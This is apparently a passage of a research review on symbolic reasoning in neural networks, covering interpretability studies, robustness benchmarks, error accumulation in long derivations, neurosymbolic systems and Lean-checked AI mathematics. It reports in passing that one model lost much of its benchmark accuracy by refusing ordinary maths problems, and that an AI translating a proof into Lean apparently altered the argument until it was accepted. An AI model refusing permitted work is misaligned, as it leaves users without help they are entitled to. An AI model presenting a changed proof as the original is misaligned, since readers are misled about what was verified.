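*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compares different types of network on a counting task. The network reads between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and has to produce as many responses as there were items before it stops. A program could do this with one variable for the count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and a record of whether the signal has appeared.

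Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find both variables in recurrent networks, which carry one vector from step to step. When they copied a count of 5 into a run with two responses left, the network typically produced five more. But the swaps were less reliable when the counts were larger or further apart. In a program, changing a variable from 2 to 15 works as reliably as changing it from 2 to 3, so Grant and colleagues call these variables graded, or symbol-like. Some of the effect may come from the data, because small counts were more common both in the networks' training and in the examples used to find the variables.

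Two-layer transformers also reached more than 99 per cent accuracy, but without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole activation after the first layer at the latest position with one from another sequence. A network that stored its count there would have continued from the wrong number, but the transformers continued as before about 96 per cent of the time. They have to recompute the difference between the numbers of items and responses at every step, because each update of a running count would take another layer.

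Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, and it did not reveal the late change in Li and Webb's networks or the shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network. Networks of the same type also do not always learn the same solution. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements and found that they consistently learned one of two mechanisms.

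Interventions can also leave the mechanism unclear. In a version of the counting task where items and responses were the same token, a rotation poorly matched the recurrent networks' activations to the single count. A more flexible linear map achieved over 95 per cent accuracy for both the program with one count and a program that counts items and responses separately. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other.

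### Why large models may differ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that experiments on grokking differ from language-model training in dataset size, number of passes through the data and the penalty on large weights. Nobody has shown that the quantitative results of these experiments carry over to language models. The order of events can also differ. In Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies, the symbolic mechanism appeared long after accuracy had converged, whereas in a language model described in the review, attention to syntax emerged before accuracy on a test of grammar improved.

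The toy tasks also remove difficulties that language models face. Brinkmann and colleagues gave each node one token as a parent and a different one as a child, so their network never had to recognise that the same name played two roles, as Bob does in the grandparent rule. They analysed only prompts that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, although training used random orders. In most of these experiments, the network learned from a single task only, whereas a language model can reduce its training error in many ways unrelated to rules.

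Yang and colleagues found few or no symbol abstraction heads in the GPT-2 models trained on ordinary text, but Li and Webb's networks, which have the same architecture as GPT-2 Small, developed such heads. The architecture therefore can't be what prevented them in GPT-2 Small. This fits Li and Webb's conclusion that data matter more than architecture, but it also means that a mechanism found in a toy network may be missing from the same kind of network trained on text.

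It is hard to tell what these results imply for models trained on ordinary language. Many words occur mostly in certain roles, which favoured the statistical solution in the experiments, but languages also have large vocabularies and many kinds of pattern, which favoured the symbolic one. The experiments don't show which influence is stronger when both are present, as they are in a language model's training data.

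## Behavioural tests of rule following and long derivations

A rule with variables applies in the same way whatever fills the variables, so researchers can test for one without looking inside a model. Accuracy should stay the same when they change the names, numbers or irrelevant details of a problem, and each step should stay as reliable when they make the problem longer. Passing such tests doesn't reveal the mechanism, since Li and Webb's small networks changed mechanism while their accuracy barely moved. Failing them is more informative, depending on the kind of failure. A symbol system running on noisy hardware would fail more often on longer problems, because it would have more chances to make an error, but not on problems that mentioned a rumour instead of a plague.

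### Changing names, numbers and wording

Strong models of early 2026 coped well with disguised problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. One replaced words with arbitrary codes, such as "3(morning)" for "morning", and listed what each code meant. Others reversed the text or wound it through a grid, and explained how to undo this. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52 per cent, but mostly because it refused to answer.

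Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53 and 47 per cent respectively. They handled the coded words fairly well and failed mainly when they had to unscramble letters or grids. These failures are largely in reading the input, because a model receives words as tokens rather than letters.

Changing only the names and numbers in school mathematics problems now makes little difference to models' accuracy. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and settings on such changes and found an average drop of 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort dropped 1.3 points. Paraphrasing the original problems lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, so ordinary rewording could account for about half of the average drop.

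The average drop grew to 8.3 points when Singh and colleagues also rewrote the story, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. This figure is inflated because the researchers used three older models to filter out many of the easier versions, and because some rewrites added a step, such as stating the change from $1,100 as "1% of her money" instead of $11.

Results from the test behind these comparisons had looked more damaging two years earlier. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with two extra relevant clauses and versions with one irrelevant clause. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the 25 models they tested.

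| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers reduced performance more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the comparison uses only 100 original problems, and that the drop from changing names and numbers is not significant in a test that accounts for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows under their critics' statistical assumptions.

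Some logically trivial changes still reduce accuracy. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 was right 94 per cent of the time on problems about who is in front of whom. Its accuracy fell to 82 per cent when every premise used the converse relation, such as "B is behind A" instead of "A is in front of B". Shuffling the premises made almost no difference. Converting "behind" to "in front of" takes an extra inference, which may explain part of the fall, but it is among the simplest inferences.

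Renaming symbols seems to do less harm. *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced logical predicates such as P and Q with "Foo" and "Bar" in 30 problems. GPT-5.2's correct answers rose from 20 to 22, and Gemini 3's fell from 12 to 10. Neither score fell sharply, but the sample is too small to show that names make no difference.

An average over random versions of a problem can also hide versions on which a model does badly. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for versions that a model would find hard, trying one substitution at a time. For Qwen 2.5 72B, accuracy on the versions they found was 9.0 per cent below its accuracy on the original problems, compared with 2.2 per cent for random versions. A system that applied a rule to any content would do badly on few versions, though some of the harder ones may involve harder arithmetic. The study covered only older open models.

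### Irrelevant details

The best models can now ignore many irrelevant rules. *QMFOL* (2026) uses logic problems whose predicates take one argument, such as "is an animal". Adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy only from 99.7 to 98.8 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.9 to 76.6 per cent. Open models also vary. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), the accuracy of most open models remained stable on four-step deductions with 32 irrelevant rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right only 65 per cent of the time with 64.

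The irrelevant clauses in the 2024 test were easier to mistake for relevant information than these rules. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Models mostly did no better when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

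Some of these items are arguably unfair, since people rarely mention a fact that has no bearing on their question. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might wonder whether the donated items count. In Singh and colleagues' results, GPT-5 with medium effort lost 3.8 points on GSM-Plus, a test that mixes irrelevant sentences with several other changes. This suggests that irrelevant sentences mislead newer models less often, but the test does not measure the effect of those sentences separately.

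### Believable conclusions and familiar facts

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two general statements. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. A person or system that judges the argument by its conclusion instead of its form will wrongly accept it.

Changing the subject matter of an argument appears to make little difference to recent models. Singh and colleagues rewrote problems from LogicBench, a multiple-choice logic test that includes some types of syllogism, and found a negligible drop in performance. But the rewrites didn't change whether an argument's conclusion was believable, so they don't show whether these models have overcome the bias that Griffiths and colleagues describe, in which world knowledge interferes with language models' judgements of validity.

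Familiar facts still influence how models reason about a text. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions about real documents and about versions with fictitious entities in place of the real ones. When the replacement changed the right answer, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious version. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from 6.0 points worse to 1.5 points better. A rule that used only what the document stated would work equally well in both cases.

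### How small errors end long derivations

Greater accuracy per step only postpones the compounding of errors. At 99.9 per cent instead of 99, and with nothing to correct mistakes, a derivation reaches the same 37 per cent chance of success after a thousand steps instead of a hundred:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This slow decline looks like a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers often give to language models. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

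| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still found this collapse in tests that used nine puzzles of adjustable size and models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It attributes the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi to local errors that compound as the solution grows.

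*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started the debate by comparing models that write long chains of thought with similar models that do not. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles. Long reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero on large ones. The researchers interpreted this failure as a fundamental limitation.

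Critics replied that parts of the test did not measure reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a very long answer. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, it would take over 300,000 tokens, more than the 200,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can handle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that another puzzle, which required ferrying pairs of people across a river in a boat with three seats, has no solution for more than five pairs.

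These objections don't explain failures on solvable puzzles with answers of manageable length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested whether small random errors could explain them. Models had to write the first moves for a puzzle with ten disks. The disks' labels were randomly ordered so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched what an accumulation of small errors would produce. Accuracy declined in the same way on another task, where the prompt contained the complete algorithm.

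The paper concludes that the models' reasoning did not fail. That is a fair reply to the claim that they lack the rule, since a noisy symbol system would produce a similar curve. But whether or not they have the rule, the models do not meet the requirement that derivations stay correct over many steps.

The simple formula also assumes that later steps are as reliable as earlier ones. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one answer and scored only the last. All the open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models were less affected. In the open models whose attention the researchers measured, 10 to 16.5 per cent of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems. The experiment suggests that the earlier steps of a long derivation can make later ones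 less reliable, though it does not show that this attention caused the errors.

### Checking and retrying

Correction changes the calculation far more than a modest gain in accuracy does. Suppose a step is wrong with probability e, a checker detects a share d of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model repeats any rejected step until it passes. The error rate that remains is

e × (1 − d) / (1 − e × d)

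With e = 0.001 and d = 0.9, this is about 0.0001. A thousand-step derivation then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time rather than 37 per cent, and needs less than one repeated step on average. A model that is only 99 per cent accurate per step would almost never complete a thousand steps unaided, but with a checker that detects 99 per cent of errors it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

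Repeating the whole derivation is less efficient. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of being right, three independent attempts have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one correct derivation, but someone still has to identify it.

A model that checks its own work may not achieve a high d, because its checking errors aren't independent of its original errors. If it subtracts the small kiwis once, it may well accept the subtraction when it rereads it. External programs that check formal proofs avoid this problem. *LEAD* (2026) describes a procedure that removes the earlier text. The model receives only the current state of a puzzle, writes one move and the next state, and then starts afresh. Old text can no longer affect its next move, but a wrong state still passes to the next step unless something detects it.

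### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Checking a chain of thought is useful only if the model's answer depends on what it wrote. Several results show that written reasoning affects performance. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, and the player has to identify the unusual one after 2 to 15 presses. Longer written reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average across eight models, but reduced the loss from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0 points. Golikov and colleagues also cite studies in which inserting errors into a chain of thought disrupted the reasoning that followed.

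However, text can influence an answer without accurately recording how the model found it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described column addition after adding two numbers by a different method. Singh and colleagues noticed a more direct sign of this in problems they excluded because rewriting had accidentally changed the numbers. Models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem. They had probably memorised that answer, which could not be correctly derived from the changed numbers.

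Models also need little of their earlier text at any one time. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), two Qwen3 models could attend only to the problem and the most recent part of their reasoning, about a tenth of its usual length. They kept roughly 90 per cent of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80 per cent on MATH-500, a harder test. The older steps may still matter, because the recent text could summarise their results. A program tracing a hundredth ancestor, for example, has to store only the person it has reached and the number of generations left. Researchers could test whether the recent text carries such a summary by changing an intermediate result in it and checking whether the answer changes as the rule requires.

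### What human errors imply

People also fall short on similar tests. In Guiomar and colleagues' game, they identified the right button in about 61 per cent of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. An ideal player would do so in 67.8 per cent. Several models used the evidence at least as well as people did, but people were better at choosing which button to press. The game tests reasoning about probability rather than logic, but Griffiths and colleagues note that what people know also sways their logical reasoning.

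People also struggle with long derivations. Hardly anyone can understand "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", though it is grammatical. Some researchers attribute this to limited memory rather than a missing rule, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of some failures in neural networks.

Unreliability alone therefore can't rule out symbolic processing in a model, unless it also rules it out in people. Griffiths and colleagues partly accept that it does in people. They expect networks trained to behave symbolically to describe the details of human reasoning better than purely symbolic models do. The comparison with people also gives no positive evidence of symbols in language models, since two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons. The pattern of errors is more useful evidence than unreliability alone. Random slips that accumulate as a derivation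 gets longer are compatible with a symbol system, but errors that depend on whether an entity is real are harder to reconcile with one.

### Studies that measure behaviour and internals together

Mondorf and colleagues tested whether a model's activations distinguish wrong answers from right ones. For each problem template, they took 200 correct answers and averaged the activations within each, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. They then measured how far a new answer's average lay from these 200, adjusting for how much the 200 varied. In Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer was further away than a right one 80 per cent of the time on the GSM-Symbolic templates. Counting the tokens that differed between the written answer and the closest correct answer gave 78 per cent, so the activations added little to what the text already showed.

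*Auditing the Judge* (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers on GSM8K and applied them to versions of the problems with new names and numbers. The probes' scores did not change significantly, but the margin of error was about 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result rules out the probes depending heavily on familiar problems, but not a small dependence.

Entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge must make predictions of this kind about olympiad problems. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled its main phase for August to November 2026 and planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight models. A model counts as failing on a problem if it solves the original but gets most of the altered versions wrong. The alterations include new names, a different setting, typing errors, irrelevant information and the removal of a premise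 so that no answer exists.

In examples the organisers selected, rephrasing one geometry problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent, and typing errors in another problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent. These single problems show that such failures occur, but not how common they are.

Entrants may use a model's weights and activations as well as its token probabilities or any other statistic of its behaviour, and the organisers score only whether the prediction is right. An entry could therefore win without identifying a variable or a rule. A winning method would count as evidence about symbolic reasoning only if it also identified the mechanism that makes the model robust, and if disabling that mechanism made the model fail on the altered problems.

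## Models joined to symbolic reasoners and proof checkers

Engineers can connect a language model to a program that does variable binding and long derivations exactly, instead of relying on the model for them. The program can take its symbols from text that the model writes or from features inside the model. In the second case, the features would literally support symbolic reasoning.

### Features as propositions

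Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, connected a rule engine to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the features. The researchers run labelled text through the model and a sparse autoencoder. For a concept such as "bridge", they look for the dictionary entries that are much stronger on words with that label than on other words. A concept can use one entry, a weighted sum of several, or a small decision tree.
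2. Turn features into propositions. Each concept has a threshold. If its score on a new text exceeds the threshold, the engine treats "bridge" as true.
3. Apply rules. People supply rules such as "if bridge and San Francisco and USA, then Golden Gate Bridge". The engine adds every conclusion that follows to its list of true propositions, and repeats this until nothing new follows.
4. Return the conclusion. The system steers the model towards the concluded concept, and the model then writes its answer.

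One of their tests, PrOntoQA, uses invented categories. A problem might include the premises that Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. To check whether "Alex is not fast" is true, the engine follows the chain from Alex to "not fast", then steers the model towards "True".

In a second test, Rail2Country, the model must name the country whose flag matches the colours of a train's cars. Some versions replace colour words with comparisons such as "like a tomato". A third test, ProverQA, uses short stories in more natural language. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

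| Problems | Llama alone | Llama with engine | Gemma alone | Gemma with engine | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colour words | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, comparisons | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
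| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

The comparison favours the engine because it received the premises as ready-made rules, while the models without it had to read them as text. Helff and colleagues also gave an instruction-tuned Llama the same rules in a structured format, but it did no better than guessing on PrOntoQA when it answered directly. It did much better when it wrote out its reasoning several times and the researchers took the most common answer, scoring 70.5 per cent on five-step PrOntoQA problems. On Rail2Country with colour words, it scored 91.3 per cent with this method, compared with 74.7 per cent with the engine.

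### Which errors come from the features

On PrOntoQA, the engine makes accuracy almost independent of the number of steps, even with badly chosen settings. When the researchers halved the steering strength in Gemma from 0.4 to 0.2, accuracy fell to about 33 per cent whether the problem took one, three or five steps. Errors in the derivation would add up over a longer chain, so these errors must occur before or after the derivation.

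The Rail2Country results separate the two. With colour words, the system detected every colour in both models, yet Llama still gave the wrong country a quarter of the time. Llama was right on 5 per cent of the trains for Nigeria and none of those for Austria, while Gemma got all of them right. The rules can't be the cause, because they were the same for both models. The most likely explanation is that steering often failed to make Llama output the country that the engine had found.

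The system misread some colours when they were described by comparison, such as "like a tomato". It detected 93 per cent of these colours in Llama and 91 per cent in Gemma, though in Gemma it recognised "like a banana" as yellow only 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the whole task fell by 12 points in Llama and 8 in Gemma.

Misread features also limited a test on harmful text, where the rules were as simple as "if terrorism, then unsafe". With decision trees, the average score over 14 categories was 83.0 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. But the score for misinformation was only 62.0 per cent. The autoencoder had no single useful feature for that category, so the reasoning engine had no reliable way to detect it.

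### Propositions without roles

The engine treats each concept as a proposition that is true or false. It represents the fact that Alex is a lempus as "if Alex, then lempus", which works because the problem is about only one individual. The grandparent rule doesn't fit this format, because a list of active features doesn't record who is whose parent. The engine would need a separate concept for every ordered pair of people and a separate rule for every ordered triple. Ten people would require 90 concepts and 720 rules.

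The same problem appears in Rail2Country. The rule for France is "blue and white and red", and the rule for the Netherlands is "red and white and blue". These conditions are logically equivalent, so the system, which usually told the two countries apart, must get the order of the cars from somewhere else. Some ProverQA rules contain variables, such as the rule that any cat who is a good tracker helps its owner, but those variables are in the rules people supplied, not in the model's features.

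### Translating activations into a vector code

A vector symbolic code can keep track of roles. Dhanraj's thesis *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (2025), based partly on work with Chris Eliasmith, uses such a code for arithmetic. The code binds roles to fillers with circular convolution, the operation in Plate's holographic scheme.

When the model reads a problem about 36 and 59, a trained encoder converts its activation into a code that holds the problem type and each digit in its role, such as 3 in "tens digit of the first number" and 9 in "ones digit of the second number". The system unbinds these roles to recover the digits and the type, then runs an exact algorithm for that type. A decoder converts the result back into an activation, which the system adds to the model's own.

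Compared with chain-of-thought prompting and with LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute, the method solved 15.4 times as many problems and had 88.6 per cent lower loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the right answer. The other methods can have solved at most about 6.5 per cent of the problems, since 15.4 times any larger share would exceed 100 per cent.

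The system intervenes only if the type of problem closely matches one that the encoder learned. None of the non-mathematical questions in Dhanraj's test exceeded the 0.8 threshold for a match, so the system did not change the model's answers. Dhanraj also tested addition and integer division, which the encoder had not seen in training. If the system mistook addition for multiplication, it would compute the product instead of the sum. Recognising that a type is unfamiliar prevents this error, but the model then has to answer without help. The system can't improve results on a new operation until someone writes a rule for it and trains the encoder to recognise it.

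As in Helff and colleagues' system, the exact step depends on accurate inputs. In the best layers, around layers 17 and 19, a linear encoder misread an average of 0.5 digits per three-digit number. If such errors were independent, it would read only about 58 per cent of numbers completely correctly. A small transformer used as the encoder reduced the average to 0.05 digits, which under the same assumption would mean reading about 95 per cent of numbers correctly.

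However, the better encoder worked best at layers 1 and 2, where the model has done little processing. Activations there still mostly reflect the input tokens, so the encoder may be translating the text itself rather than concepts the model has computed. If so, its success, like that of flexible alignment maps, reveals little about the model.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A model can also pass symbols to a program as text. Tokens are already discrete, so this requires no thresholds or encoders. The most important such program is the proof assistant, which checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

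According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), a company called Axiom has a model that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. The system has sometimes produced a complete proof of an open research problem in about 24 hours without human help.

Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, applies its rules to the form of each expression and checks the last step as strictly as the first. This makes very long derivations possible. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. If undetected errors occurred at random, at an average of one per million lines, a text of that length would have about a two-in-a-million chance of containing none. The model and the checker together therefore meet the requirement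 that derivations stay correct over many steps, whether or not the model could meet it alone.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Somebody still has to establish that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

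for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any purported proof of it. A subtler mistake could produce a true, provable statement that isn't the intended theorem.

This is hard to rule out when the definitions are long. Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to Xena, no one is known to claim they have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

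A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI asked to translate a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is still proved, but readers can't assume that the written proof explains why it is true. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve.

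Finally, the kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, it accepted an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, as its creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them has a formal proof of consistency, but the proof relies on the consistency of set theory and doesn't cover compiler bugs.

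### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows the difference a proof checker makes. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, since a sign error changes the form of an expression.

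However, of the 290 theorems with Lean code that Xena counted, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones for many of the other papers.

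The model can also write long, correct arguments that no checker has verified. More than half of the manuscripts in the release had no Lean code, and few have turned out to be wrong. By 10 October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, had counted 14 further proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and, by OpenAI's account, fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 in the release, or about 6 per cent of all those it attempted.

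### Whether symbols are tools or part of the reasoner

People who disagree about symbols interpret such successes differently. Lampinen (2026) argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that symbol systems are external tools for an intelligence that isn't itself a symbol system. In this view, people are good at finding patterns and poor at formal logic. They write equations down to turn a hard inference into a series of easy ones, and with practice they learn to do some of the steps in their heads, though imperfectly. Connectionists proposed this account of human reasoning forty years ago, and Lampinen thinks it also describes how language models do mathematics.

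Lampinen draws evidence from human reasoning and from AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In an experiment on basic group theory, participants worked through several examples and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish errors, which would be surprising if their reasoning rested on an exact symbol system. At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's system reached the silver-medal standard by reasoning in Lean, with a language model guiding the search, after people had translated the problems. In 2025, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard.

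The Olympiad comparison shows that a system doesn't need a symbolic component while solving hard problems. It doesn't show that removing Lean caused the improvement, because the language models had improved in the meantime. The evidence about people is also limited, since a symbol system with a poor memory would make mistakes too.

Defenders of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs, think the symbolic part deserves more of the credit. Dhanraj gives the basic argument that a language model needs a component with explicit logical rules when exactness matters, because the model samples each token from a distribution learned from text and doesn't represent such rules explicitly. The PrOntoQA results fit this argument, since accuracy no longer declined on longer reasoning chains once a symbolic engine was added.

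Gary Marcus, who has long argued for such combinations, is more cautious about OpenAI's results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he objects that OpenAI disclosed too little to show what produced them. The model might have written each proof in one attempt and used Lean only to check it afterwards, or it might have revised many drafts using Lean's feedback. Marcus writes that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or merely "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" in a field where programs can verify answers. Leech and colleagues' findings support his complaint about disclosure, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

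The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) also emphasises the role of people, attributing the result to a collaboration that Alpöge guided for months. His guidance is a good reason not to credit the network alone with that proof. The same argument is weaker for the October manuscripts, which the model produced in bulk, and for the recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Lampinen notes came from a general-purpose language model.

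Lampinen and Marcus could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about their significance. Lampinen accepts that models may use programs and formal verification during and after training, but thinks this doesn't change what kind of reasoner they are, just as using algebra software doesn't change what kind of reasoner a mathematician is. Marcus thinks it matters a great deal, because a method that depends on automatic verification may not work in law or medicine, where no program can check the answer.

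Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by training two copies of a model, one with feedback from Lean and one without, and then testing both without tools on long arguments in a field that has no checker. If the copy trained with Lean did better on these arguments as well as in mathematics, it would have learned something general from the symbol system, as Lampinen's account predicts. If it did better only in mathematics, that would support Marcus's suspicion. Researchers could also look in both copies for the attention heads that bind variables in the ABA task, to find out whether practice with an external symbol system strengthens symbolic mechanisms inside the network.
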